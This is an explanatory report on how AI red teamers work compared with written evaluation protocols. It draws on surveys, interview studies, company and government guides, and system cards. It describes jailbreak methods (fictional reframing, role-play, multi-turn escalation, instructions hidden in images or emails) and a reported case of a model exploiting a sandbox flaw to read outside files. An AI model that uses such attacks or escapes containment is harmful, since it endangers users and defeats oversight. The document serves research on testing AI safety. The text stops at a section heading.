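# How AI red teamers work in practice, compared with written evaluation protocols

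## What red teaming is, and how practice can depart from a protocol

AI red teaming is adversarial testing in which testers try to make an AI system do something harmful, insecure or unintended, so that its developer can fix the fault before someone else encounters it. Testers may be salaried staff, hired experts, crowdworkers or volunteers, and some now leave much of the work to testing agents, which are AI systems that write and send attacks. Organizers who want orderly results first write a protocol, a plan that sets the targets, the instructions to testers, the limits, the scoring and the form of the report. Testers can depart from this plan in ways that no report mentions. These departures matter because companies and governments cite red teaming as evidence that a system is safe to release.

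### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming is much older than computers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic church set up a Devil's Advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the color to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues instead trace the color to the Cold War, when the enemy in American simulations was the Soviet Union. In both accounts, the red team played the enemy to find weaknesses in its own side's plan. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers how to challenge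 assumptions.

Computer security had borrowed the idea of red teaming by the 1980s, when the National Security Agency used red teams to probe classified systems. The "tiger teams" of the 1990s did similar work for hire. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that many hackers, once treated as criminals, moved into these jobs. Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018 that looked for offensive and false output as well as security holes. In 2022 Google DeepMind used one language model to generate test cases for another, and Anthropic told crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and left them to judge what counted as harmful. In August 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers attacked models from eight developers at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. A US executive order that October, since rescinded, defined AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws.

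The term stretched along the way, and not everyone is happy about it. One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that a lot of so-called AI red teaming is ordinary checking that a company should do before any release, whereas red teams exist "for the stuff you haven't considered." Majumdar and colleagues have a related complaint: red teaming used to question a whole plan from its conception, and AI companies have shrunk it to poking at a finished model. (The two groups are not fully independent witnesses, since the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit, had a hand in both works.)

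Military red teams deliberately work outside standard procedure, and Singh and colleagues argue that standardizing them could make them less useful. If the same is true of AI red teams, a tester who follows the protocol exactly may be doing the job badly. But a regulator who wants to compare two models needs testers to follow the protocol closely for both.

### The four steps

Singh and colleagues drew on 26 interviews, a literature survey and observation at three public events. They conclude that most red-teaming exercises on generative AI have four steps. Someone gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to find or provoke bad behavior, and analyzes the evidence to repair the system and test later ones.

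AI companies invite very different people to red team their models. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI sought help from more than 50 experts, mainly in cybersecurity and in trust and safety, the work of policing online platforms. Anthropic used several hundred untrained crowdworkers.

The access an organizer gives a red team largely determines which threats the test can examine. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, compares the organizer to a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone persuading an employee to open the door, it gives the team personnel files instead, because lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. In either case the bank has chosen a threat model, which is a description of the system, its weak points and the circumstances in which they might matter.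 The test will teach the bank little about dangers outside that description.

The third step is mostly prompting. A tester can send a fixed test set (a list of prompts written in advance) or test adaptively, basing each attempt on the system's last answer. Software does a growing share of this work. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, and 190 of them were automated.

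In the last step, a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether each attempt succeeded. A finding is a recorded case of misbehavior that meets the exercise's criteria. The attack success rate is the share of attempts the judge scores as successful.

### What a protocol fixes and what it leaves open

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain wants to put a chatbot on its website and writes a two-page protocol. Ten testers will each spend two hours with a trial copy of the chatbot. They will work in English and look for advice that could injure a customer, under three headings: doses, combinations of medicines, and medicines for children. They may not enter real patients' details. A pharmacist will read the logged conversations and mark any answer that could lead to injury as a finding. The report will give the number of findings under each heading and the attack success rate.

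The protocol specifies the target, the time, the topics, and the judge. It does not specify how a tester should open a conversation, how long to persist after a refusal, or whether to pose as a worried parent or a nurse. It also does not cover what to do with an alarming answer that fits none of the headings, or whether two rewordings of one question count as one finding or two.

The protocol also does not define an attempt, which affects the reported attack success rate. Suppose the testers log 60 attempts and the pharmacist accepts 12, for a rate of 20 percent. If the testers also made 40 false starts and closed those windows without logging them, the rate over everything they tried is 12 percent. The testers did not cheat, because the protocol left them to decide what counted as an attempt.

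Real protocols leave similar gaps. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions and the exercises around them differ on thirteen dimensions, including length, examples, time limits and incentives. Some of the instructions don't define a harmful response.

A longer protocol would close some gaps, but there are old reasons to doubt that any could close them all. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, distinguishes work-as-imagined, people's assumptions about how work should go, from work-as-done, what happens in practice. The distinction has roots in French ergonomics of the 1950s. The writer of a procedure must also imagine the conditions of the work, usually from another place and an earlier time, with little chance to correct mistakes. Most workplaces, unlike a chip factory, can't afford to hold those conditions nearly constant, so Hollnagel treats the gap as information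 about the work and asks managers to keep variation within acceptable limits. *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, by Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, goes further and argues that the remedy should never be to make practice comply with the plan. For a test, "never" seems too strong. Testers need latitude to search for faults, but if a pharmacist applies a different standard of injury each afternoon, the resulting count is unreliable.

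Suchman's Xerox study *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) explains why plans fall short even when people write their own. Suchman compares a plan to a map. A map can omit most of the terrain because the traveler will see it, but it helps only if the traveler matches it to the terrain on the spot. Plans therefore guide action without determining it, and accounts written afterwards tend to leave out the improvising and make the action look fully planned. Instructions also fall short because, as Polanyi (1962) points out in *Tacit Knowing*, people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and a medical student who has learned the list of symptoms must still learn to recognize the disease at the bedside. Learners have to work out for themselves what the instructions leave out. Polanyi allows that close study can identify some components of a skill, but not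 the knack of combining them.

### Four kinds of departure

A departure is any difference between the written protocol and what the tester does, including work the protocol doesn't cover. It helps to distinguish four kinds, and the pharmacy example can illustrate each.

Improvisation is a departure from the protocol that the tester chooses during the test in response to what the system does. For example, a tester tries a question in Spanish on a whim, sees that the chatbot's usual warnings have disappeared, and spends the next half hour in Spanish although the protocol requires English.

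Another tester, whom the chain pays per finding, finds a wording that works and submits it thirty times, changing only the name of the medicine. A shortcut like this saves effort or earns a score without serving the protocol's purpose.

A retired pharmacist on the team can tell when a model that is refusing a request will soon comply, and she keeps pressing in those cases. When a colleague asks how she knows, she says the answer "sounded unsure." She is using a tacit strategy, which is a way of searching that a tester uses reliably but has not written down or cannot fully state.

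An imposed limit is a narrowing of the test by a manager, client or regulator, whether or not it is written down. For example, on the morning of the test, a product manager may ask everyone to leave out children's medicines because the supplier is still working on them. If that limit is written into the protocol, testers who obey it are following the protocol, but their search is just as narrow as if the limit were unwritten.

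The boundaries between these are not sharp. The tester with the thirty medicines might have been checking how far one fault extends, which would be improvisation and rather good practice, but the log would look the same either way.

### More findings, wider coverage, or a result one can read

People who disagree about whether testers should stick to the protocol often care about different measures. Some care about the finding rate, which is the number of valid, distinct findings per hour or per conversation. The thirty near-copies raise the attack success rate but count as only one finding, and the testers could have used that time to look for another fault.

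Coverage is a separate measure of how much of the range of possible harms, users and situations the test has examined. The half hour in Spanish increases it. The retired pharmacist may produce more findings than anyone else but add little coverage if her knack keeps leading her back to the same sort of refusal. A high finding rate among people who behave like attackers is also weak evidence about everyone else, such as a tired parent asking about cough syrup at midnight. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

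An exercise can do well on both counts and still produce a result that nobody outside it can interpret. The Spanish findings are real, but if the report includes them in the English total, the chain can no longer compare this month's rate with last month's. A line in the log would fix that. Leaving the manager's request out of the report would be worse, because readers would see no findings on children's medicines and assume that an untested area was safe. Although no tester did anything wrong, this is the most likely of the four examples to get somebody hurt.

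### Why so few people have watched

Outsiders rarely get to watch testers work and compare what they do with the protocol, which would be the obvious way to study departures from it. Gillespie and colleagues point out that companies do this work in largely proprietary ways, that non-disclosure agreements may bind employees, and that neither companies nor employees have much incentive to reveal their practices. The work is even harder to trace when a company passes it to outside vendors, often overseas. Although Gillespie and three coauthors work at Microsoft's research arm, their essay uses no internal company information. Singh and colleagues observed public events, but to learn what happens inside companies they relied on interviews, mostly with people whose names and employers they concealed.

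The evidence about how red teamers work in practice is mostly indirect. Written protocols and published reports show what organizers intended and what they were willing to publish. Feffer and colleagues, who could use only public documents, note that some organizations release their full instructions, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention red teaming without describing the instructions. Anything an organizer explained aloud may not appear in any document. Reports also have the flaw that Suchman identified in retrospective accounts, so a report that describes an orderly test is weak evidence that the test was orderly.

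Interviews reach the professionals whom documents leave out, and they are the best source on motives and on pressure from employers. But they record what people say about their work, which can differ from the work itself. Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, calls what people say or write about work "work-as-disclosed" and lists reasons for the difference. The speaker may not know the work well, may struggle to convey it, or may fear the consequences of candor. A tester under a non-disclosure agreement has good reason to fear them. Interviews are worst at capturing tacit strategies, which testers cannot put into words.

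Logs don't depend on anyone's memory. CSET observes that a full query log holds every prompt and response in a run, including the repeats that a summary figure omits. A log can show that a tester sent the same wording thirty times, but not why, or what the tester's manager had said. Crowd work and public events have supplied large open collections of logs, but crowdworkers and conference volunteers may not behave like a salaried team working toward a release date.

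Comparisons between fixed test sets and adaptive testers come closer to measuring the value of improvisation, because they can show how many faults testers find only by reacting to the answers. But the adaptive testers may also have more time or skill than whoever wrote the fixed set, in which case the comparison overstates the benefit of adapting.

Controlled experiments deal with that by changing one thing at a time. Feffer and colleagues varied only the instructions and kept the attacking model and its method fixed, so they can attribute differences in the results to the wording with some confidence. Their attacker was a language model, which had no employer to please or fee to earn, so we can only guess how far its reactions carry over to human testers.

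## What written protocols and published reports contain

Feffer and colleagues first collected the instructions that other organizers had used, then varied instructions in their own experiment. They started with the works in three earlier reviews of red teaming, searched four scholarly databases for more, and followed references until new papers stopped adding anything. They excluded red teaming in other fields, stock jailbreaks (ready-made prompts that get a model past its safety training), and attacks that manipulate a model's internals without prompts or training, since those have no instructions to read. They kept 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods.

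Three authors then read overlapping portions of this material, labeled what varied, and merged their labels over several rounds into thirteen dimensions. Two authors later rechecked the texts because definitions of harm had got mixed up with examples and scoring rules. The team also used a commercial AI research tool to compare the works, and they admit it may have influenced which dimensions they noticed. Another team might well have ended up with ten dimensions, or sixteen, so the ranges are more informative than the number of dimensions.

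| Dimension | Range in practice |
|---|---|
| Domain | Any harmful behavior at all, or one named area such as medicine |
| Length | A single line, or several hundred words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, a one-line gloss, or many categories with criteria for each |
| Expertise | No requirement, or a professional license |
| Target and access | A chat window, or programmatic access to a deployed agent |
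| Activity guidelines | A list of forbidden actions, or an order to disregard ethics |
| Role in the workflow | Prompting only, or separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no flag afterwards, or a numerical score during the attack |
| Format | Free-form notes, or a compulsory template |
| Resource limits | Thirty minutes to two weeks for people; often a query budget for software |
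| Synchronization | Everyone together at an event, or each tester alone |
| Incentives | Fixed pay, prizes or an appeal to AI safety; reward signals for software |

Several of these, such as pay and time limits, are conditions of the exercise rather than part of the written instructions, and they seem harder to find out. The review's appendix gives a duration range for only nine of the 38 human exercises, and a range for the number of testers for 19. Feffer and colleagues don't explain the gaps, but the most likely reason is that the original reports left the figures out.

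### Open invitations and lists of categories

The review reprints five real sets of instructions, all written for people. The shortest, at 73 words, is from the Korean university KAIST, which asked participants to provoke harmful answers about *jibangdae* (universities outside Seoul) and offered hint cards to anyone who got stuck. KAIST didn't define a harmful answer, and neither did Anthropic in its 169-word instructions to crowdworkers in 2022. Anthropic gave four sample topics, including help with a crime, and encouraged the workers to make up their own.

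Meta's 2021 instructions are shorter than Anthropic's but much more specific. Meta asked crowdworkers to get a chatbot to use offensive language and defined three types: hate speech, personal attacks and profanity. It capped each message at 30 words and told testers not to use obviously offensive words themselves. The longest of the five sets of instructions, at 373 words, comes from a competition involving the UK's AI Security Institute. It sets out categories of bad behavior by AI agents, along with rules of engagement.

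A list of categories leaves less to the tester's judgment, but it still leaves some. Meta also asked its testers to mark whether each reply would be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. People disagree about what is acceptable, so two testers could follow the instructions correctly and still flag different replies.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, took almost the opposite approach with cybersecurity professionals, who earned $2,000 for ten hours' work. Its 159-word instructions told them to carry out the test "as you normally would" and to use their judgment about what deserved their time. The firm rules were mostly meant to prevent damage. For instance, testers could not delete data and had to ask before doing anything more likely to harm than help. Almost any way of searching for faults would comply with these instructions, so a reader learns almost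 nothing from them about how the testers searched.

A text that looks complete may be only part of what testers received. Feffer and colleagues reprint 169 words from Anthropic's exercise, but they also cite a rule against covering several topics in one conversation, which is not in the reprinted text. The rule matters when reading the logs, because a tester who wanted to change the subject had to start a new conversation.

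### Instructions for people and for testing agents

Organizers write very different instructions for AI agents and human testers. They typically assign an agent a role, such as expert red-teaming assistant, and a goal, and then often tell it that it has no legal or ethical constraints. They give people a statement of the objective, perhaps some suggested strategies, and frequently a list of things they must not do. Feffer and colleagues suggest that people need boundaries to take part responsibly, whereas an agent's own safety training may stop it from attacking at all.

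PAIR, a published automated method, also scores answers during the attempt, whereas people usually judge an answer, or learn someone else's judgment, afterward. A judge scores each answer, and the attacking model uses the score to rewrite its prompt, for at most 20 queries. PAIR's instructions are more than 500 words long and specify the exact output format. The 2022 DeepMind project gave its attacking model only one line, the start of a list of questions to ask someone.

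An agent's instructions can be a fuller record than a person's because nobody gives the agent extra guidance in conversation. This is roughly true of PAIR, but not of an attacker that its developers have fine-tuned (trained further for the task), because the instructions omit whatever the model learned in training. DeepMind's single line reveals as little about the attack as "as you normally would" reveals about a security professional's.

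The broad contrast between people and agents is reliable, but the finer points are less so. Feffer and colleagues say that instructions for people tend to be long, yet four of the five sets they reprint have fewer than 170 words. They also write in one passage of their appendix that many automated methods use worked examples, and in another that such examples are largely absent.

Feffer and colleagues conclude from this variety that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without the testers' instructions. If publishing the instructions would help attackers, they propose that organizers at least describe them on the thirteen dimensions. The conclusion seems right for rates but would be too strong for single findings. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the chain has a problem whatever the testers' instructions were.

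### The 2024 survey and its question bank

Two years earlier, Feffer had led a broader survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). It used public reports and news stories to examine six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its Gopher model, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and the DEF CON event of 2023. It also classified 104 research papers.

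The six exercises had little in common. Two developers mentioned six or seven months of testing before release, while crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Organizers published specific examples of harmful output from only three exercises, and a full set of attacks from only one, an Anthropic exercise with 38,961 attacks. Nobody reported the complete cost of an exercise. All six exercises found problems, and no developer withheld a model as a result.

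Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming was "ill-structured," with vague goals, no agreed scope and no standard for reports. They argued that presenting it as the answer to every AI safety concern came close to security theater, which gives the appearance of protection but provides little. But they also found that in every case red teaming had revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Its loose structure may be part of why it works, so adding structure alone may not fix it. Readers of public reports also cannot tell a disorganized exercise from an organized one that was poorly written up. Feffer and colleagues partly acknowledge this limitation, noting that companies may do more privately than they disclose.

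Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with risks on which people disagree about what counts as harm, such as hate speech. Instructions most need a definition of harm when they cover these risks.

As a remedy, the survey offers a list of questions for organizers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, they should state which version of the model they are testing, which threats they are considering, what would count as success, and what blind spots the team might have. During the exercise, the questions cover time, computing power, instructions, access, permitted methods and automated tools. Afterwards, organizers should say who will see the report, justify anything they withhold, account for the resources they used, and name the person responsible for fixes. The survey also recommends that reports identify significant risks the team knowingly left untested.

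An organizer who answered all of these questions would produce a far better report than most of the six. But the bank doesn't include questions about whether the testers followed the instructions or whether anyone changed the plan during the exercise. It does include a question about how well the exercise met the criteria set during planning, which works only if those criteria didn't change during testing.

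### A company's method and a government's guide

Two later documents describe the work in more detail. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI organizes tests by outside experts. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out fifteen steps for companies that build or provide systems based on language models. Both show what organizers intend rather than what happened in a single exercise, although the Japanese institute revised its guide after trying the method on a working system.

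| | Ahmad and colleagues | Japan AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Outside experts, with a mix of professions, backgrounds and languages to suit the model | An attack planner and domain experts, with outside contractors if skills are short |
| Hours | No figures, though they call the work costly in time and money | The plan includes a schedule; the report gives the date and time of testing |
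| Access | Four stages, from a model without safeguards to the released product | With or without inside knowledge, on a development, staging or live system |
| Instructions | Open-ended for unknown risks; set topics and threats for structured tests | Written attack scenarios, which the team turns into repeatable procedures |
| Changes of plan | Outside testers can refine or broaden the areas of testing | Testers should change or add scenarios when they discover something |
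| Failed attempts | The standard record is of findings | Logs should hold every attack input; the report details successes |

When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often starts by giving testers open-ended instructions and letting them explore as they choose. The interface also influences the search. Ahmad and colleagues note that a chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labeling screen directs testers to specific tasks.

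Testers hand in a narrower record. OpenAI usually asks for the prompt and the model's answer (or the whole conversation), the category of the problem, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level or other context that helps explain the issue. These records show how the tester judged an answer but not necessarily how she came to ask the question. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that documentation will have to change as conversations get longer and models use more tools.

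In one of the paper's examples, testers of GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI built defenses and new tests in response. The paper doesn't say whether a tester was checking for imitation or noticed it by chance. A chance discovery would give OpenAI reason to allow the next testers more unplanned time with the model, but if a tester had a hunch, OpenAI would do better to find out what prompted it.

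The Japanese guide is more procedural, but it also expects testers to adapt. The team first draws up scenarios of what could go wrong, then works out how an attacker might cause each one. It tries many known attacks on the model, often with automated tools, and has experts check the apparent successes by hand because the tools produce many false alarms. It then combines the attacks that work into procedures for attacking the whole system. For this stage, the Japan AI Safety Institute calls the prepared attacks "only a starting point" and tells testers to pursue any new weaknesses they notice.

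The institute's rules on records are stricter than OpenAI's. For manual tests, it recommends a proxy, a relay between the tester and the system that records every attack passing through it, successful or not. The main stated use of these records is to repeat an attack after a repair and check that it no longer works, but a complete log would also let later readers see which attacks failed. The rules also cover one kind of imposed limit. If a team decides not to test a high-risk scenario for social or other reasons, the report should still mention it.

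The attack planner writes up the results from the log and, where necessary, checks them for factual errors with the system's managers. The managers then write the final report themselves, adding the likely effect on the business. This division of labor is sensible because the managers know the system and have to fix it, but it also means that the people whose product failed the test choose what senior management reads about the failure.

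### System cards in 2026

The public sees a system card and perhaps a few launch announcements, but not logs or internal reports. A system card is the document that a company publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities, safeguards and test results.

In its 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external jailbreak testing followed by repairs. The company reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked, then ran new attacks with its latest automated attackers. In a companion document, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra safer on difficult requests drawn from real use and human red teaming.

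Human findings thus become a fixed test set. Ahmad and colleagues had recommended this in 2024 because human testing is expensive and automated tests are easy to repeat. A fixed set allows clear comparisons between models, but they can be skewed by how the requests were collected. If testers collected them by attacking the older model, that model scores badly partly because requests were chosen for making it fail. The newer model would then look better even if fresh attacks worked equally well on both.

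A refusal rate also counts failed attempts. Astra refused more than nine in ten requests on the cyber tests. But those requests were prepared in advance, so the rate doesn't show how many approaches a human tester tried and abandoned before finding one that worked.

Anthropic's cards contain some of the same details. In June 2026 Anthropic reported internal and external red teaming of the cyber safeguards on Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with the company's Mythos 5. Puresource News reported that a bug bounty for Fable 5, which rewarded people for finding faults, involved more than 1,000 hours of testing and produced no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many forbidden topics). Reporting the hours makes a negative result much more useful. Adding the number of testers would make it more useful still, since ten experts with 100 hours each can try things that 500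 visitors with two hours each cannot. The testers could also have found any number of narrower jailbreaks without finding a universal one.

The card for Mythos 5.1 includes a finding that looks less planned. Anthropic says an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and reported it "for transparency." Anthropic was right to include it, because a card that covered only the planned categories of harm could easily have omitted a fault in the test environment, and readers would have known less about what the model does when containment is weak.

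### What the documents cannot show

Gray Swan told its testers to take questions to a contact at the university running the study, and to get permission before doing anything more likely to cause harm than provide value. Each answer was in effect an extra instruction for one tester, and it could allow or rule out a whole line of attack without changing the 159 words of written instructions. At a live event, an organizer can give such an instruction to the whole room by answering one question aloud.

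Unreported attempts are a larger problem, because readers can't distinguish a topic where testers found nothing from one that nobody tried. Under a system that records findings, a tester who spends a day on medical advice and gets nowhere may have nothing to submit, even though her day is good evidence that the model is fairly robust on that topic. A proxy would preserve her prompts, but not the ideas she rejected before typing them. Publication narrows the record further. Ahmad and colleagues list selected examples that influenced a developer's decisions among the things it might disclose. Those examples are a reasonable choice for explaining the decisions, but they are a poor sample of the testing.

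Documents also tend to leave out the order of events. The Japanese guide calls for procedures that someone else can repeat, and a good procedure omits failed attempts. The final list of scenarios may also combine those the team wrote in advance with those it added after noticing something odd. Suppose a report lists ten scenarios with a successful attack under each. The team planned excellently if it wrote all ten beforehand, but if it added four afterwards to fit its discoveries, the original plan missed four faults and the next team should not rely on a similar plan.

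## What testers say about how they search for faults

Reports and logs leave out some of testers' attempts and ideas, so someone has to ask the testers about them. Three groups of researchers have interviewed testers, and Microsoft's AI red team has written about its own work. These sources are good evidence of what testers try but weaker evidence of how well it works, partly because the testers who agreed to talk may not be typical.

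### Whom the researchers asked

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They started with the people who were most active in sharing jailbreaks online, then asked each of them for more names. The group included professors, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. After the first interview, the researchers began asking people to share their screens and think aloud while attacking a model, so the study did not rely only on their memories. By the time the study appeared in *PLOS ONE* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025), many of the techniques had stopped working on the most popular models.

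Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, looked instead for people who had made or used red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts meant to provoke bad behavior. They ranked 107 candidates by downloads, citations and similar measures, invited 76 and interviewed 22. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students. Three of the 16 people they invited from industry accepted. The results therefore mostly describe academic researchers, who need a publishable method at least as much as a list of faults.

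Singh and colleagues had closer contact with companies, since nine of their 26 interviewees worked in industry. But they recruited people through their own networks and then through their interviewees' contacts, and the two nonprofits behind the study, which research the harms of AI, probably know more critics of red teaming than enthusiasts. Besides DEF CON, the researchers observed an expert test of election misinformation in January 2024 and a community event in Tulsa a month later.

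In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe what Microsoft's team learned from more than 80 operations up to October 2024. None of the interview studies draws on as much experience. But the writers are Microsoft employees praising methods they use, based on cases they selected, and they thank the company's "thought leadership team" for making the paper possible. They don't report how many operations found nothing.

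### Why the search is rarely systematic

Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand. They tagged more than 2,000 passages, with help from an interviewee they had invited to join the analysis. In their account, red teaming is a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits. It depends on a community of people who share results, and on what they call an alchemist mindset, in which testers mix things together and see what happens, often without knowing why. They describe the search as manual partly because they chose to study people who write prompts by hand.

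The researchers distinguish techniques from strategies. A technique is a concrete thing to try in a conversation, such as writing in capitals or starting a fresh session. A strategy also involves knowing why and when to try it. They list 35 techniques under 12 strategies, in five families: changes of language, rhetoric, imagined worlds, fiction, and "stratagems" such as regenerating an answer until a bad one appears. The interviewees supplied most of the technique names, but the researchers made up the strategy names, so testers don't pick a strategy from this list and then work down to a technique.

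Inie and colleagues found that their interviewees' approaches were "rarely as systematic or as detailed" as strategy in the military sense. They give several reasons. Each attack tends to be a one-off because either the goal or the model is new. Prompts are fragile because developers keep patching the holes. And nobody can list all the possible solutions in advance. A detailed plan would soon be out of date, so testers mostly design an attack while carrying it out. The researchers call this "reflection-in-action," a term from the philosopher Donald Schön.

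Some of the disorder may come from testing as a hobby rather than from the models themselves. Apart from the professionals, most interviewees spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, which left little reason to write a plan. But one professional team attacked its first systems with a methodical framework taken from academic research, then went "back to square one" and built a new set of tools by doing what Twitter users were doing. Some interviewees were more systematic. One made a grid with ten or 20 angles of attack on one axis and attributes such as race, age and disability on the other, and tested the intersections to see where the model failed most.

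Microsoft's team, two years later, seems much more orderly. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from the possible damage and work backwards. In one of their examples, an assistant summarizes a user's email. The damage might be that the user clicks a malicious link, the attacker might be a scammer, and the route might be an email with hidden instructions for the assistant. The team describes every attack under the same headings: the system, the person the tester is imitating, the steps, the weakness and the impact. This approach is closer to military strategy than anything the hobbyists described, and it rules out tests that don't matter. The team sees no point, for example, in sending encoded messages to a small model that can't decode them. However, the headings don't show how the tester found the fault.

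### Finding a weak answer and following it

Twenty of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed described red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. The other two described it as classification, in which someone defines harmful content beforehand and the tester checks whether the model produces it. Good work means covering the space without wasting queries under the first description and matching the correct labels under the second.

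Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the two views to people's training, linking the search view to reinforcement learning (teaching software by rewarding it) and the classification view to language processing. Their data fit this poorly, because only two of the fourteen participants who named language models or language processing as their expertise saw the task as classification. A simpler explanation is that most papers in the field describe red teaming as search, and graduate students read those papers.

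These researchers often use a program to search for faults. A person searching by hand tries things until an answer looks weak, then explores that weakness further. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two, spent on something he hadn't meant to try. Another would start with a harmless version of a question and ask for slightly more each turn, for as long as the model kept answering. Teams also search this way. Paras, an industry practitioner, told Singh and colleagues that when somebody finds something weird, others on the team look for similar things until they start to see a pattern.

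The Microsoft cases show why it is hard to write such a search down beforehand. In one operation, the team tried a range of techniques on a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused harmful requests in typed text but often complied when the instructions appeared inside an image, so images were the better route of attack. In another operation, the testers first got an application to reveal the names of some internal functions, then got it to write a script that used those functions, and finally ran the script to extract private data. They could not have written instructions for the second step in advance because they needed the function names from the first.

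Nineteen of the 22 academic researchers studied only single-turn prompts, where the tester sends one message and judges one reply. Software can still use one reply to write the next prompt, but it can't gradually overcome a model's refusals over a conversation. One of the three who studied longer exchanges reported that a model may refuse a dangerous request made outright and later give detailed instructions to someone who hides the purpose over several turns. Single prompts are presumably popular because they are cheap to run and easy to score, but the datasets these researchers have released mostly omit a strategy that human testers rely on heavily.

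### Putting the request in a different light

Many of the techniques that Inie and colleagues cataloged are ways to reframe a request. The tester asks for the same content as a story or a poem, gives the model a character to play, or describes a world in which the usual rules don't apply. One interviewee thought this worked because the model's priorities depend on the context, so its safeguards stop working when the context changes.

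Reframing is the easiest strategy to teach, because testers can list the frames, and it is also easy to automate. Bullwinkel and colleagues built an open-source toolkit, PyRIT, that can produce variations on a starting prompt and run several published attacks. They say it moved their operations from fully manual work to human work supported by software. But frames that are easy to list are also easy to patch. Inie and colleagues note that techniques go out of date sooner than strategies do, which suggests that a protocol should tell testers to try new framings and to expect any particular list to go out of date.

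Bullwinkel and colleagues also claim that simple, hand-made attacks often work as well as, and sometimes better than, gradient-based ones, which use calculations on the model's internals to find the most harmful change to the input. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible for finished products. Few outsiders can see a commercial model's internals, and the weak point is often elsewhere in the product. In one case, it was an outdated video component with a well-known type of security hole, which an attack on the model alone would have missed.

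But simple attacks have low status in research. One participant with a background in machine learning told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that he didn't much like work on rewriting prompts because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology." If enough researchers feel this way, published methods will lean towards clever attacks over the crude ones that a product team most needs to know about.

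### Knowing something the model gets wrong

At DEF CON, a community college student who chose the name GNAReddy asked a model about her home town, a place in India so small that, she said, even Google doesn't know it. The model gave only a general reply. The question took no technical skill, but few other people in the room could have asked it and recognized that the answer was empty.

Singh and colleagues call this cultural expertise and distinguish it from expertise in AI and from expertise in a professional domain such as medicine. Roxana Daneshjou, a physician who also works on machine learning, told them that good results on medical licensing questions don't reflect the practice of medicine, and that someone who practices it knows where a model is likely to fail. Gavin, a security practitioner, said he is hard to offend and didn't know how he would approach offensive content on behalf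 of people who aren't white, middle-class, middle-aged men.

Zhì, an expert on AI governance, complained that companies recruit people "off the street" with no training in testing and then treat their results as valid. This is a fair objection to a poorly prepared exercise, but it doesn't apply to a case like GNAReddy's, where anyone who knows the town can check the finding.

Practitioners told Singh and colleagues that testers who know too little about a system don't know where to begin, and that those who know it too well become complacent and look for familiar faults. But Emma, an academic who had tested models for several companies, felt that each job built on the last and led her to question things she wouldn't have thought to question before. Both views could be right if experience makes a tester better within her specialty but not outside it. In that case, an organizer could keep the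 experienced testers and add people with other specialties instead of replacing the whole team every time.

Microsoft's team brings in subject experts when neither its own staff nor a language model can judge an answer, as happens with questions about medicine and chemical or biological weapons. None of the 22 people in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming. Several had such contacts for other projects, and one said that only professionals could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. The researchers study how people interact with computers and recommend that people in their field help fill the gap. They therefore have an interest in finding one, although a count of zero leaves little room for interpretation.

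### Borrowing prompts, and borrowing ideas of harm

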